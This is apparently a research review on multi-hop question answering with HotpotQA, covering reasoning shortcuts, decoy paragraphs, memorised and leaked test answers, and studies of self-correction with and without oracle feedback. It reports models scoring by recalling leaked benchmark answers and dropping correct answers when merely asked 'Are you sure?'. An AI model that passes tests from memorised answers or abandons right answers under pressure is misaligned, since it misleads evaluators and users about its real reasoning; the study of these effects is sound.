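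Better distractors could fix the questions in the 35% row. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, and if there were a second, the model would need the film to tell them apart. Better distractors would not help with the next two rows, where one paragraph is enough to answer the question. Those rows add up to 34% of bridge questions, far above the HotpotQA team's 6%, even allowing for the comparison questions in the team's sample.

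The disagreement is probably about when a question counts as needing a paragraph. Kaiser Ventures has one founder, so a reader can name him from the company's paragraph alone. Confirming that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding requires the other paragraph. The HotpotQA team seems to have counted that confirmation as part of the task, and Min and colleagues did not.

### Adding decoys

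A model may not use a shortcut even when one exists. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested whether an ordinary model does use them. They first read 50 bridge questions and found that 26 could be answered without the first hop. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer, the World's Best Goalkeeper, without knowing who the father is.

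They removed such shortcuts by adding decoys, usually called adversarial distractors. A decoy is a copy of the paragraph containing the answer, with the answer changed (here to "World's Best Defender") and the bridge entity's name replaced by an unrelated one. The decoy matches the end of the question just as closely as the real paragraph does. A model that has identified the father as Peter Schmeichel can ignore the decoy, because it is about someone else.

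The EM score of a network like the 2018 one fell from 42.32 to 26.67 on the development set when Jiang and Bansal used four decoys for each paragraph containing the answer. In 96.3% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the new answer included text from a decoy. Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions, about 21% of the set, unchanged, so the drop on bridge questions was about 20 points.

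Training on decoys brought the score back up to 37.65. The network may have learned to make both hops, but in an experiment by Min and colleagues, a model that could not combine paragraphs also recovered most of its score. They replaced the usual distractors with paragraphs chosen to mislead their one-paragraph model, and its F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After retraining on distractors of the same kind, its F1 rose to 60.10. Since the model still had no way to combine paragraphs, it must have learned other shortcuts.

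*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that decoy paragraphs forming a plausible but wrong chain also misled a range of language models, including larger ones such as GPT-4.

### Taking a paragraph away

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) removed paragraphs instead. They use "disconnected reasoning" to mean reaching an answer without letting one gold paragraph affect how the model uses the other. Their test works on any model that gives a confidence score with its answer.

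Let *C* be the ten paragraphs, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the two gold ones. The model answers the question once from *C* without *f*₁ and once from *C* without *f*₂, and the researcher keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence. Neither run contained both gold paragraphs, so a right answer cannot have come from combining them. For each question, the researcher then takes the lower of two scores:

disconnected score = min(F1 with all of *C*, F1 of the more confident partial answer)

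The average over all questions estimates how much of the model's F1 could come from disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an F1 of 71.9, with only 17.5 points left over for combining facts. The much weaker 2018 network had about the same number left over. By this measure, most of the progress between the two models was in disconnected reasoning.

The 17.5 figure is probably too low. A model might combine both paragraphs when it has them and still guess correctly when one is missing, and the test counts that answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test unfairly penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact. This problem is minor for XLNet but large for current language models. A model that has learned that Andrew Wood fronted Mother Love Bone can properly connect him to Malfunkshun without the Mother Love Bone paragraph.

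A model can identify the right evidence without connecting the two hops, so joint metrics, which score the evidence along with the answer, don't fully solve the problem. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on inputs that each lacked a gold paragraph and merged its outputs. It identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. They then made the test stricter by giving a model credit for a question only if it also recognised that the versions with a missing paragraph had insufficient evidence. This cut the answer F1 available through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

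### Answers from memory

A language model can also answer from memory without making both hops. It has learned much of Wikipedia's content, and it may have been trained on HotpotQA's development questions, because they have been public, with their answers, since 2018.

A closed-book model can answer correctly by recalling the separate facts or by recalling the answer itself, and it gets the same score either way. A model that recalls who fronted Mother Love Bone, and then recalls his earlier band, has made both hops. But it may instead have memorised the question together with the answer, "Malfunkshun", in which case it has made neither hop and any reasoning it writes plays no part in producing the answer.

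Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, removed the documents from a long-document version of HotpotQA. GPT-4o still matched the reference answer on 41% of questions and DeepSeek-V3 on 39%. They treat this as a sign of leaked test data, but these scores also reflect facts the models legitimately know and some lucky guesses. If a fifth of the questions are comparisons, guessing between two options would contribute about ten percentage points.

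Another of their tests comes closer to detecting memorised answers. They reworded each question so that its original answer should no longer be right, left the documents unchanged, and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer on 40% of questions, GPT-4o on 18% and DeepSeek-V3 on 13%. The models could have produced some of these answers by matching words in the question to the documents, which still contained the original answer, rather than from memory.

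A third approach is to rewrite the documents so that a model answering from memory gets the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues changed the key evidence for the 71% of HotpotQA questions they had flagged as leaked. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced names and other key phrases in 300 HotpotQA passages, then paraphrased the passages by translating them into Chinese and back.

| Model | Study | EM, original | EM, rewritten |
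|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues | 69 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fang and colleagues | 72 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | Wu and colleagues | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| o1-preview | Wu and colleagues | 78.4 | 68.2 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the rewriting. Fang and colleagues generated several versions of each passage and kept the one that clashed most with what a model would expect, in one case moving something from Dubai to Mars. When they used a randomly chosen false answer instead, GPT-4o scored 49. Rewriting can also make a question easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The same procedure raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 23 to 33 on MuSiQue, which a loss of useful memories can't explain. The drops are therefore only a rough guide to how much these models relied on memory. But the models often gave the new answer when the text changed, which shows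 that they took many of their answers from the text.

Wu and colleagues also wrote 300 two-hop questions about fictional passages and asked about each hop separately. When GPT-3.5 got the full question right, it got at least one sub-question wrong 57% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4 and 16% for o1-preview. Exact match will have rejected some correct sub-answers because of their wording. Even so, a right answer seems to be better evidence of sound steps in stronger models.

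### Questions that do need both paragraphs

HotpotQA can still be useful for studying two-step reasoning, because one paragraph isn't always enough to answer most of its comparison questions. To say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, a model needs both dates, since one date alone rarely settles it. Using a set of rules, Min and colleagues put 45% of comparison questions in this group. For another 36%, whether one paragraph is enough depends on the facts. If a model is asked whether two things are both magazines and the first is not, it can answer "no" without checking the second. Only 17% are always answerable from one paragraph.

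The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on the first two groups. But chance is about 50% when a question has two possible answers, so a single right answer is still weak evidence that a model made both hops. For example, a model comparing two authors' dates can misread both and still name the right author.

If the proportions Min and colleagues found hold for the whole development set, about 1,600 of its bridge questions and 700 of its comparison questions need both paragraphs. Those roughly 2,300 questions, out of 7,405, are enough for a self-correction experiment if someone first identifies them.

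The full wiki setting helps with weak distractors, because Wikipedia has many actresses who held government positions, but it doesn't remove the problem. The one-paragraph model still had an F1 of 53.12 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two gold ones.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) was an attempt to prevent shortcuts from the start. It joined two existing one-step questions whenever the answer to the first appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become a question about who succeeded the first President of Namibia.

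They then deleted the linking name from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and had trained models try to answer it from ten paragraphs. If the models came close to the right answer, the team rejected the pair, because a model could skip the first hop. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter. The first question also had to be hard to answer without its paragraph, which limits answers from memory. The team used paragraphs that other questions in the pool relied on as distractors, so that a supporting paragraph would not stand out.

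The filters made shortcuts less effective but did not eliminate them. A model that reads only one paragraph had an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Human F1 fell much less, from 84.5 to 78.0, so the new questions are mainly harder to answer by shortcut. Models can still answer some questions from memory. In Fang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered 27% of MuSiQue questions without documents. *CRiT-QA* (2026) goes further by rewriting MuSiQue's reasoning chains and passages with fictional facts and adding misleading alternatives.

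HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences, but MuSiQue marks only the supporting paragraphs, as *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes. A researcher who switches to MuSiQue therefore has to read the paragraph to find the sentence that the model missed.

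## Do models improve when they are told that their answer was wrong?

Models do improve on HotpotQA when they are told that their answer was wrong. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had language models retry the questions they had got wrong, and accuracy rose by 12 to 25 points, depending on the model and on what it could read. But the models received oracle feedback, a verdict based on the reference answer, so the experiment tests only what a model can do once it has been told that it failed. The paper brought HotpotQA into the debate about self-correction, and several later systems copied its design.

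### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three parts. An actor answers the question, an evaluator judges the answer, and a self-reflection model criticises failed attempts. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models with different instructions. On HotpotQA, the evaluator scores answers by exact match. The models' weights never change, so the actor can learn from a failure only through text in its prompt.

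On the Mother Love Bone question, a run might go like this:

1. The actor reasons through the question and answers "Pearl Jam".
2. The evaluator compares this with "Malfunkshun" and reports that the answer is incorrect.
3. The self-reflection model reads the reasoning and the verdict. It writes, for example, that Pearl Jam was the band of the man who released "Return to Olympus", and that the next attempt should look for the band Andrew Wood sang in.
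4. The program stores this reflection in a memory that holds up to three.
5. The actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the answer matches the reference or when the model has failed three times in a row.

Shinn and colleagues ran the loop on 100 questions, which their published code draws at random from the distractor set. They tested three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step from memory. In the second, it also received the gold paragraphs, so that its errors would reflect poor reasoning rather than missing evidence. In the third, a ReAct agent had to find the evidence by searching Wikipedia.

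They put the overall gain on HotpotQA at 20 points. With the gold paragraphs, the model failed 39% of the questions at first, and reflection raised its accuracy by 14 points. An appendix gives results for three OpenAI models, although no row matches both of those figures:

| Condition | Model | First attempt | After retries | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold paragraphs | GPT-3 | 60% | 77% | 43% |
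| Gold paragraphs | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 71% | 33% |
| Gold paragraphs | GPT-4 | 68% | 80% | 38% |
| Search | GPT-3 | 30% | 55% | 36% |
| Search | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 38% | 16% |
| Search | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 20% |

The last column, calculated here from the other two, is the fix rate, which is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects. All three models fixed a larger share of their errors when they had the gold paragraphs, probably because they didn't also have to find the evidence.

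Shinn and colleagues describe self-correction as an ability that emerges in stronger models. Their evidence is that reflection did not improve a small open model's score on a coding test. The HotpotQA results don't show the same trend, since GPT-3, the oldest of the three models, gained the most in both conditions.

### Why the score can't fall

The loop retries only wrong answers, and a question counts as solved once the model answers it correctly. The cumulative score therefore can't fall, and it doesn't measure how often a model would abandon right answers if asked to review them.

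Outside a benchmark, nobody has sorted the right answers from the wrong ones, so a model may also revise answers that were right. Suppose a model starts with 61 right answers and 39 wrong ones, and revision fixes 14 of the wrong ones. If revision also spoiled 14 of the right ones, a break rate (the share of right answers made wrong) of 23%, the gain would disappear. Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment can't measure this rate, but Jie Huang and colleagues later repeated the setup with and without the reference labels.

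Retries can also raise a cumulative score by luck. Let *a* be the accuracy on the first attempt, *p* the chance that a retry of a failed question succeeds, and *k* the number of retries. If *p* is the same for every failed question and every retry, the expected score is

*S* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If a model's initial accuracy (*a*) is 0.61 and each of three retries on a missed question has a 14% chance of success, its final accuracy (*S*) is about 0.75. Retries alone would therefore match the 14-point gain, even if reflection didn't help.

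Shinn and colleagues checked for this by letting the agents retry without reflections. These baseline agents ran at a temperature of 0.7 and solved none of the questions they had failed. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 0.7 repeated attempts should differ somewhat.

Two later papers make that result harder to interpret. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke et al., 2023) lists Reflexion among earlier work that ran at temperature 0. At that setting, a retry with the same prompt nearly always repeats the first answer, so the baseline would have had almost no chance to improve. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2023) reports that repetition helps a little. On 100 HotpotQA questions, a plain ReAct agent using GPT-3.5 scored 32% with one attempt, 38% with the best of 50, and 42% with the best of 250.

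Reflexion scored 51% in the same comparison. If 50 plain attempts solve only about six more questions, luck over a few retries probably explains little of Reflexion's gain.

However, the label "pass@1", which Shinn and colleagues give the scores in their appendix, is misleading because it normally means success on a single try. When discussing coding, they argue that a system can't claim a pass@1 score if it relies on the real tests to find its bugs. The HotpotQA scores don't meet that standard, because the reference answer determines whether the agent tries again.

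### How much "incorrect" gives away

Shinn and colleagues stress that the model corrects its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". This is a fair point when the question is open-ended. If the model learns that Pearl Jam is wrong, every other band remains possible, and it still has to find the right answer, Malfunkshun.

When a question has only two possible answers, telling the model that its answer is wrong reveals the right one. One of the paper's examples asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model counted six for Craig and seven for Doherty, and answered Doherty. After being told that this was wrong, it counted seven bands for each man and concluded that Craig had been in more. The grader accepted this answer, even though it contradicted the model's count.

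Such cases could account for much of the gain. About a fifth of HotpotQA's development questions are comparisons. In a sample of 100 questions with the same mix, a model that gets 39% of comparisons wrong would miss about eight. Many comparisons have only two options, so the model could fix those errors by switching to the other option. Exact match also marks some right answers wrong because of their wording, and the model only needs to rephrase those.

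Shinn and colleagues helped separate these effects with an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They gave one version of the agent its previous attempt, and another version both the attempt and a written reflection. The version with the reflection scored eight points higher. In the printed examples, the record of an attempt ends with the grader's verdict, so both versions probably had the information to rule out the previous answer. Ruling out wrong answers is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which makes the eight-point gain better evidence for reflection than the headline gain of 20 points.

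That is still only eight questions out of 100. It is also unclear whether the advice in the reflection made the difference, because any extra text changes the prompt and could change the model's answer. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would be a useful control.

A second ablation, on 50 hard coding problems in the language Rust, shows how much the method depends on a signal of success. There the model wrote its own tests and ran them, so it didn't need a reference solution. GPT-4 scored as follows:

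| Tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection without tests made the results worse. Shinn and colleagues explain that the model couldn't tell when its program was already right, so it kept editing and introduced errors. The differences are only four problems each, but they are consistent with the concern about break rates. On HotpotQA, checking against the reference answer provides the feedback that tests provide in coding.

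### Do the reflections identify the mistake?

The grader handles detection, which leaves localisation and correction to the model, and the HotpotQA score can't separate those two.

In some of the paper's examples, the reflection is clearly right. One question asks what field a Nepalese politician's degree is in. The model first answered "Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine", which describes Master of Science degrees in general. It then wrote that it had mistaken the question for one about a category of degrees and corrected the answer to "Engineering".

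In another example, the model's score improved even though it had misdiagnosed its error. The question asks for the best-known "'Allo 'Allo!" role of an actor who starred in the television film "Grown-Ups". The model found the film's cast, which included Sam Kelly, but then looked up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in it. This was a first-hop error. In its reflection, the model blamed its search for the show's title and recommended looking up Kaye, which was the step that had gone wrong. On the next attempt, it looked up Kelly instead and correctly answered "Captain Hans Geering".

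Poor advice can also accumulate in memory. In an example from *Retroformer*, the question is who published the 1996 book to which Rick Santorum's "It Takes a Family" was a response. After earlier failures, the agent had three reflections in its prompt, two of which contained advice to add Santorum's name to the search. It followed the advice and found an article identifying the 1996 book as Hillary Clinton's "It Takes a Village". The agent still needed to find that book's publisher, but it answered "Rick Santorum".

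Yao, Heinecke and colleagues tried to make reflections more useful by training the model that writes them. They used a small model with seven billion parameters and left the actor unchanged. The training signal was the change in score from one attempt to the next:

rating of a reflection = F1 of the next attempt − F1 of the failed attempt

They ran the actor at temperature 0 so that differences between attempts would come mainly from the reflections. They collected 3,383 reflections from 3,000 training questions, and 1,084 of these reflections had a positive rating. So before the full training, only about a third of reflections led to a better answer, even by a measure that gives partial credit.

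Training helped most on the first retry. With GPT-3 as the actor, the plain ReAct agent solved 34% of 100 test questions. Reflexion reached 42% after one retry and 50% after four, while Retroformer reached 48% and 54%. With GPT-4, the gap between Reflexion and Retroformer after four retries was two points. Better reflections therefore seem to reduce the number of attempts needed more than they increase the number of questions that can be solved, although gaps of two to six questions in 100 could be due to chance.

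### Who supplies the verdict in later systems?

Retroformer still depends on the reference answer, both to train the reflection writer and to score attempts at test questions. Other systems that followed Reflexion also use the reference, but not always at the same stage:

| System | Source of the verdict | Questions judged between attempts | HotpotQA score without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
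| *Reflexion* | Exact match with the reference | Test | 39% to 51% (GPT-4, search) |
| *Retroformer* | F1 against the reference | Training and test | 34% to 54% (GPT-3, search) |
| Language Agent Tree Search | Environment that holds the reference | Test | 32% to 63% (GPT-3.5, search) |
| SAGE | Checker that compares output with the expected answer | Test | 54.1% to 74.9% (GPT-3.5) |
| MetaReflection | Environment that holds the reference | Training only | 43.67% to 55.00% (GPT-4, gold paragraphs) |

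Zhou, Yan and colleagues openly describe their HotpotQA test as an "oracle setup". They argue that it allows a fair comparison of how well agents use good feedback. Their system, LATS, doesn't have to start again after a failure. At each point it samples five possible next steps, which produces a branching tree of partial attempts, and it can return to an earlier branch. It gives each partial attempt *s* an initial value

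*V*(*s*) = λ × LM(*s*) + (1 − λ) × SC(*s*),

where LM(*s*) is the model's own rating of the attempt and SC(*s*) is higher for steps that the model proposes repeatedly. On HotpotQA, λ is 0.5, so the two count equally. When an attempt reaches a final answer, the system uses the verdict to update the value of every step that led there. It also favours branches it has rarely tried. After a wrong answer, the model writes a reflection, and the search stops at the first right answer or after 50 attempts.

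LATS scored 63% with reflections and 58% without them. Adding reflection to a plain ReAct agent had raised its score by 19 points, so Zhou, Yan and colleagues suggest that search and reflection fix the answers to many of the same questions. Removing the model's own ratings cut the LATS score to 37%, about the same as taking the best of 50 plain attempts. The ratings therefore seem to carry useful information about which unfinished attempts are going well. They are closer to error detection than anything in the Reflexion experiment, although the verdict still determines when the search stops.

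In *SAGE* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024), a second agent, the checker, compares each output with the expected answer. It can also comment on what went wrong, so the model may receive more than a bare "incorrect". In the paper's HotpotQA example, the question is which case came to court first, Miller v. California or Gates v. Collier. The model chose Gates, and the checker replied that this was incorrect and that the model hadn't confirmed the years. The model then chose Miller, the only option left. The system also changes how the agent manages its memory, so reflection may not account for all of the 20.8-point gain.

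A verdict can also help a model learn lessons for other questions. *ExpeL* (2023) uses Reflexion's loop to collect experience on training tasks, retrying each until the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts. *METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) turns reflections on training failures into general instructions, such as including a person's profession when searching for them. The agent then uses these instructions on new questions without being told whether its answers are right.

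This design avoids two problems with Reflexion. The agent can't eliminate an answer that the grader has rejected, and the instructions can lower the score as well as raise it. GPT-4 improved from 43.67% to 55.00% with the gold paragraphs, from 37.33% to 47.33% with distractors, and from 19.58% to 35.00% as a search agent.

However, Gupta and colleagues chose HotpotQA questions that the agent had consistently failed but could fix within three rounds of reflection, so the gains come from questions on which the method was already known to work. GPT-4 also got 43.67% of the gold-paragraph questions right without the new instructions, which suggests that many of the original failures weren't stable.

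Reflection may not be essential to the improvement either. PromptAgent, which uses labelled errors to search for a better prompt, scored 51.75% with the gold paragraphs and 46.25% with distractors. MetaReflection scored 3.25 points higher in one setting and about one point higher in the other, on 80 test questions.

More recent work trains the acting model as well as the reflection writer. *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (2025) trains the two together and includes HotpotQA among its tests. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, train agents to recover from faulty tools and respond to corrections from users. They want the trained agent to notice failures on its own, though the training signal still comes from external programs that check whether each task succeeded. They evaluate it on multi-step tool-use tasks, where a failed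 tool call can return an error message, unlike a wrong answer in HotpotQA, which usually produces no warning.

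## Do models improve when asked to review an answer with no hint?

In experiments on HotpotQA from 2023 to 2025, most models gained little or nothing from reviewing their answers without a hint, and some got worse. In this setting, called intrinsic self-correction, the model must decide for itself which answers to change, because no grader identifies the wrong ones as one did in Reflexion. Some researchers report that review lowers accuracy, while others report that it raises accuracy as long as the prompt doesn't push the model to change its answer. Both groups used HotpotQA, but their test conditions differed too much for their scores to be directly comparable.

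### Reflexion's questions without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, took the 100 questions that Shinn and colleagues had used and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any documents. The model first answered the question. It then reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, and finally it answered again with the feedback in its prompt. The review and the new answer could be repeated once. The scores are exact match:

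| Model | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopping when right | One round, no reference | Two rounds, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 29 | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 59 | 49 | 43 |

When the reference answer was used to decide when to stop reviewing, GPT-4 corrected ten of its 51 wrong answers and kept all 49 right ones. Without the reference, its score fell six points. If review fixed the same ten answers in both runs, it must also have made 16 of the 49 right answers wrong, or about a third. The true figure may differ, because both models ran at temperature 1 and could answer differently from one run to the next. GPT-3.5's score hardly changed in either condition. Even with the reference, it fixed only three of its 74 wrong answers, probably because a model working from memory often lacks the fact it needs.

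Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. Their intuition is that a well-trained model given a good first prompt should already produce close to its best answer. A request for review adds text to the prompt but no new information about the question, so it may only pull the model away from that answer.

Huang and colleagues' evidence for this diagnosis comes from other benchmarks, because their 100 HotpotQA questions were too few for this analysis. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, one round of review cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often look relevant, which may make them easy to switch to.

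### Does neutral wording help?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) attribute the negative results to a temperature above zero and prompts that hint at a mistake. They set the temperature to zero and compared three sets of prompts.

The "find problems" prompts, which they took from Huang and colleagues, tell the model to find problems with its answer and then to "improve your answer". The "correct or incorrect" prompts ask whether the answer is correct and, if it isn't, where the logic fails. The neutral prompts avoid both words. They ask the model to verify that the response is "the most appropriate answer" and then to "answer the original question". On HotpotQA, the scores were:

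| Model | Before review | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 22 | 45 | 47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 80 | 86 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 47 | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 55 | 54 | 60 |

All four models did best with the neutral prompts. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests a set of 100 questions, so GPT-4 Turbo's gain is probably one question, Mistral's three and Llama's five. Only GPT-3.5's gain of 16 points is large.

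Huang and colleagues used the "find problems" wording for maths and commonsense questions but Reflexion's prompt for HotpotQA, so the criticism of that wording applies less directly to their HotpotQA result.

#### Why GPT-4 starts at 88 in one paper and 49 in the other

The scores differ mainly because Liu and colleagues gave the models documents to read, while Huang and colleagues gave them none. Liu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they followed Reflexion in using the version of HotpotQA "that incorporates contextual information". Huang and colleagues' score of 49 therefore mostly measures what GPT-4 remembered, while the 88 mostly measures how well it could read.

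The documents may not explain the whole gap. In Reflexion, GPT-4 scored 68 on its first attempt with the gold paragraphs, 20 points below the figure from Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, and may also have graded more leniently.

#### Is GPT-3.5's gain a change of format?

GPT-3.5's starting score of 31 is suspiciously low for a model that was given the documents. Shinn and colleagues got 57 from GPT-3.5 with the gold paragraphs. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 47 in the same experiment. GPT-3.5 may often have found the right answer but put it in a sentence that the grader rejected. If so, a review could raise the score just by shortening the reply.

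Liu and colleagues don't print any HotpotQA prompts or replies, but their examples from other benchmarks fit this explanation. In a maths example with the neutral prompts, the final reply is only a number. In one with the "find problems" prompts, it is several sentences defending the calculation. The extra text doesn't affect the score on those benchmarks, where only the number or letter is graded, but under exact match it would make a correct answer count as wrong. The "correct or incorrect" prompts end with the same request to answer the original question as the neutral prompts, and they raised GPT-3.5's score almost as much.

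The gain is also much larger than GPT-3.5's gains on other benchmarks. With the neutral prompts, the model gained 0.08 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.31 on GSM8K, and its next-largest gain on any benchmark was 5.58. Much of the 16-point improvement is therefore probably due to a change of format. Confirming this would require the replies, so that both sets of answers could be graded by meaning.

Huang and colleagues had already warned about gains of this kind, which can appear when the review prompt contains an instruction missing from the first prompt. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly require it to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement, GPT-3.5's coverage of the words rose from 53.0% to 81.8% without any review. Reviewing the improved text then lowered coverage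 to 75.1%.

### What the wording changes

Liu and colleagues explain the harm from leading prompts with a simple model. Suppose that a prompt makes a model change a share *h* of its answers at random. Let λ be its accuracy before the review and *k* the number of possible answers to each question. The expected change in accuracy is

*h* × [(1 − λ)/(*k* − 1) − λ].

The first term is the chance of reaching the right answer after abandoning a wrong one, and the second is the loss from abandoning right answers. The total is negative whenever the model was more accurate than random guessing, which means λ is above 1/*k*.

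Most HotpotQA questions have a very large number of possible answers, so random changes almost never correct a wrong answer and mostly lower the score. GPT-4 Turbo started at 88, so randomly changing about 9% of its answers would be enough to produce the eight-point fall under the "find problems" prompts.

The real changes weren't entirely random. Liu and colleagues counted them for GPT-3.5 on the 1,221 questions of CommonsenseQA:

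| Prompts | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | 149 | 32 | 43 |
| "Correct or incorrect" | 57 | 16 | 39 |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | 17 |

Neutral wording helped mainly because the model changed fewer of its answers, 40 instead of 224. It also fixed fewer errors, 12 instead of 32, which is a fix rate of only 4%.

But the model was better at choosing which answers to change when the prompt was neutral. About a quarter of its first answers were wrong. With the neutral prompts, 29 of the 40 answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 75 of 224 with the leading "find problems" prompt, which is not much better than picking at random. So GPT-3.5 had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful, but the leading prompt mostly suppressed it. That counts against the strongest reading of Huang and colleagues' claim that models can't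 judge their own answers. It doesn't show much ability to correct them, because 17 of the 29 wrong answers became different wrong answers.

### What temperature changes

The argument about temperature concerns the moment when the model decides whether its first answer was right. Let α be the probability that it accepts the answer at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, that probability becomes

*p* = α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*)).

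If α is 0.8, the model accepts the answer 80% of the time at temperature 1 and about 94% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the acceptance rate approaches 100%. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes rejects an answer it would usually accept.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdict consistent but not necessarily correct. If the model tends to accept a wrong answer, it will accept that answer every time. The benefit depends on how often the model favours the correct verdict, which is still disputed.

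Liu and colleagues tested temperature only on CommonsenseQA. For GPT-3.5, review changed accuracy by this many percentage points:

| Prompts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | −7.6 | −8.8 |
| Neutral | +0.1 | −1.9 |

Changing the wording made a difference of about seven points, and changing the temperature one or two. GPT-4 Turbo was less sensitive to temperature during review. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to give its reasons before its verdict, whereas GPT-3.5 gives the verdict first.

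GPT-4 Turbo's largest gain from review mostly brought an unusually weak first attempt up to the model's normal level. At temperature zero, review raised its score from 81 to 84.5 on 200 questions. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers already scored between 84.5 and 86.5, and review changed those scores by at most half a point.

Huang and colleagues also ran some of their tests at temperature zero, using the same version of GPT-4 Turbo. When they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or by one problem. With Liu and colleagues' neutral prompts, its accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95%, also by one problem out of 200. The two papers have opposite titles but almost identical results for this model and benchmark.

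Llama 2 did much worse with the same request to verify. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and to 41.5% after two. Liu and colleagues could object that the request contains the word "correct", which they consider biasing. Still, the result makes it hard to accept their claim that the ability is universal, at least without very careful wording.

### Why models abandon right answers

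Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, gave three OpenAI models 100 HotpotQA questions with supporting text. Every answer went through review, whether it was right or wrong:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Break rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 66% | 66% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 65% | 17.9% | 12.0% |
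| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 55% | 19.7% | 20.5% |

None of the models improved. o1-mini's score stayed the same because it corrected six wrong answers and made six correct ones wrong. For the other two models, the rates don't match the accuracy. GPT-4o's rates imply that it corrected four answers and made 12 wrong, which would leave it at 59% accuracy, and GPT-3.5's rates imply 57%. At least one figure in each of those two rows must be wrong or come from a different run.

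Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give the temperature as zero in an earlier version of the paper, so a temperature of zero was not enough to produce a gain on HotpotQA. But the prompt's wording wasn't neutral in Liu and colleagues' sense. It came from Reflexion. Zhang and colleagues removed statements that the model had failed, such as "You were unsuccessful in completing the task", but the prompt still asked for a "new plan of action", which a model with a right answer doesn't need.

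Reflexion's prompts were written for failed attempts. If Huang and colleagues kept a statement of failure in the prompt when they removed the labels from their HotpotQA test, GPT-4 was told that its right answers were wrong before it reviewed them. Part of its fall from 49 to 43 could then be a response to false information.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a review can change the score without finding an error. The question asks for the first name of Jack Benny Binion's father, and the model answered "Lester". In its review, the model wrote that this was correct but a fuller answer would be better, then gave the father's full name, 'Lester Ben "Benny" Binion'. Both answers identify the right man, but at most one can be scored as correct under exact match.

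#### Reading a question as an objection

To find out why models change right answers, Zhang and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because it makes changes easier to follow. They asked the model "Are you sure?" and told it to think and answer again. Over ten rounds of this, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

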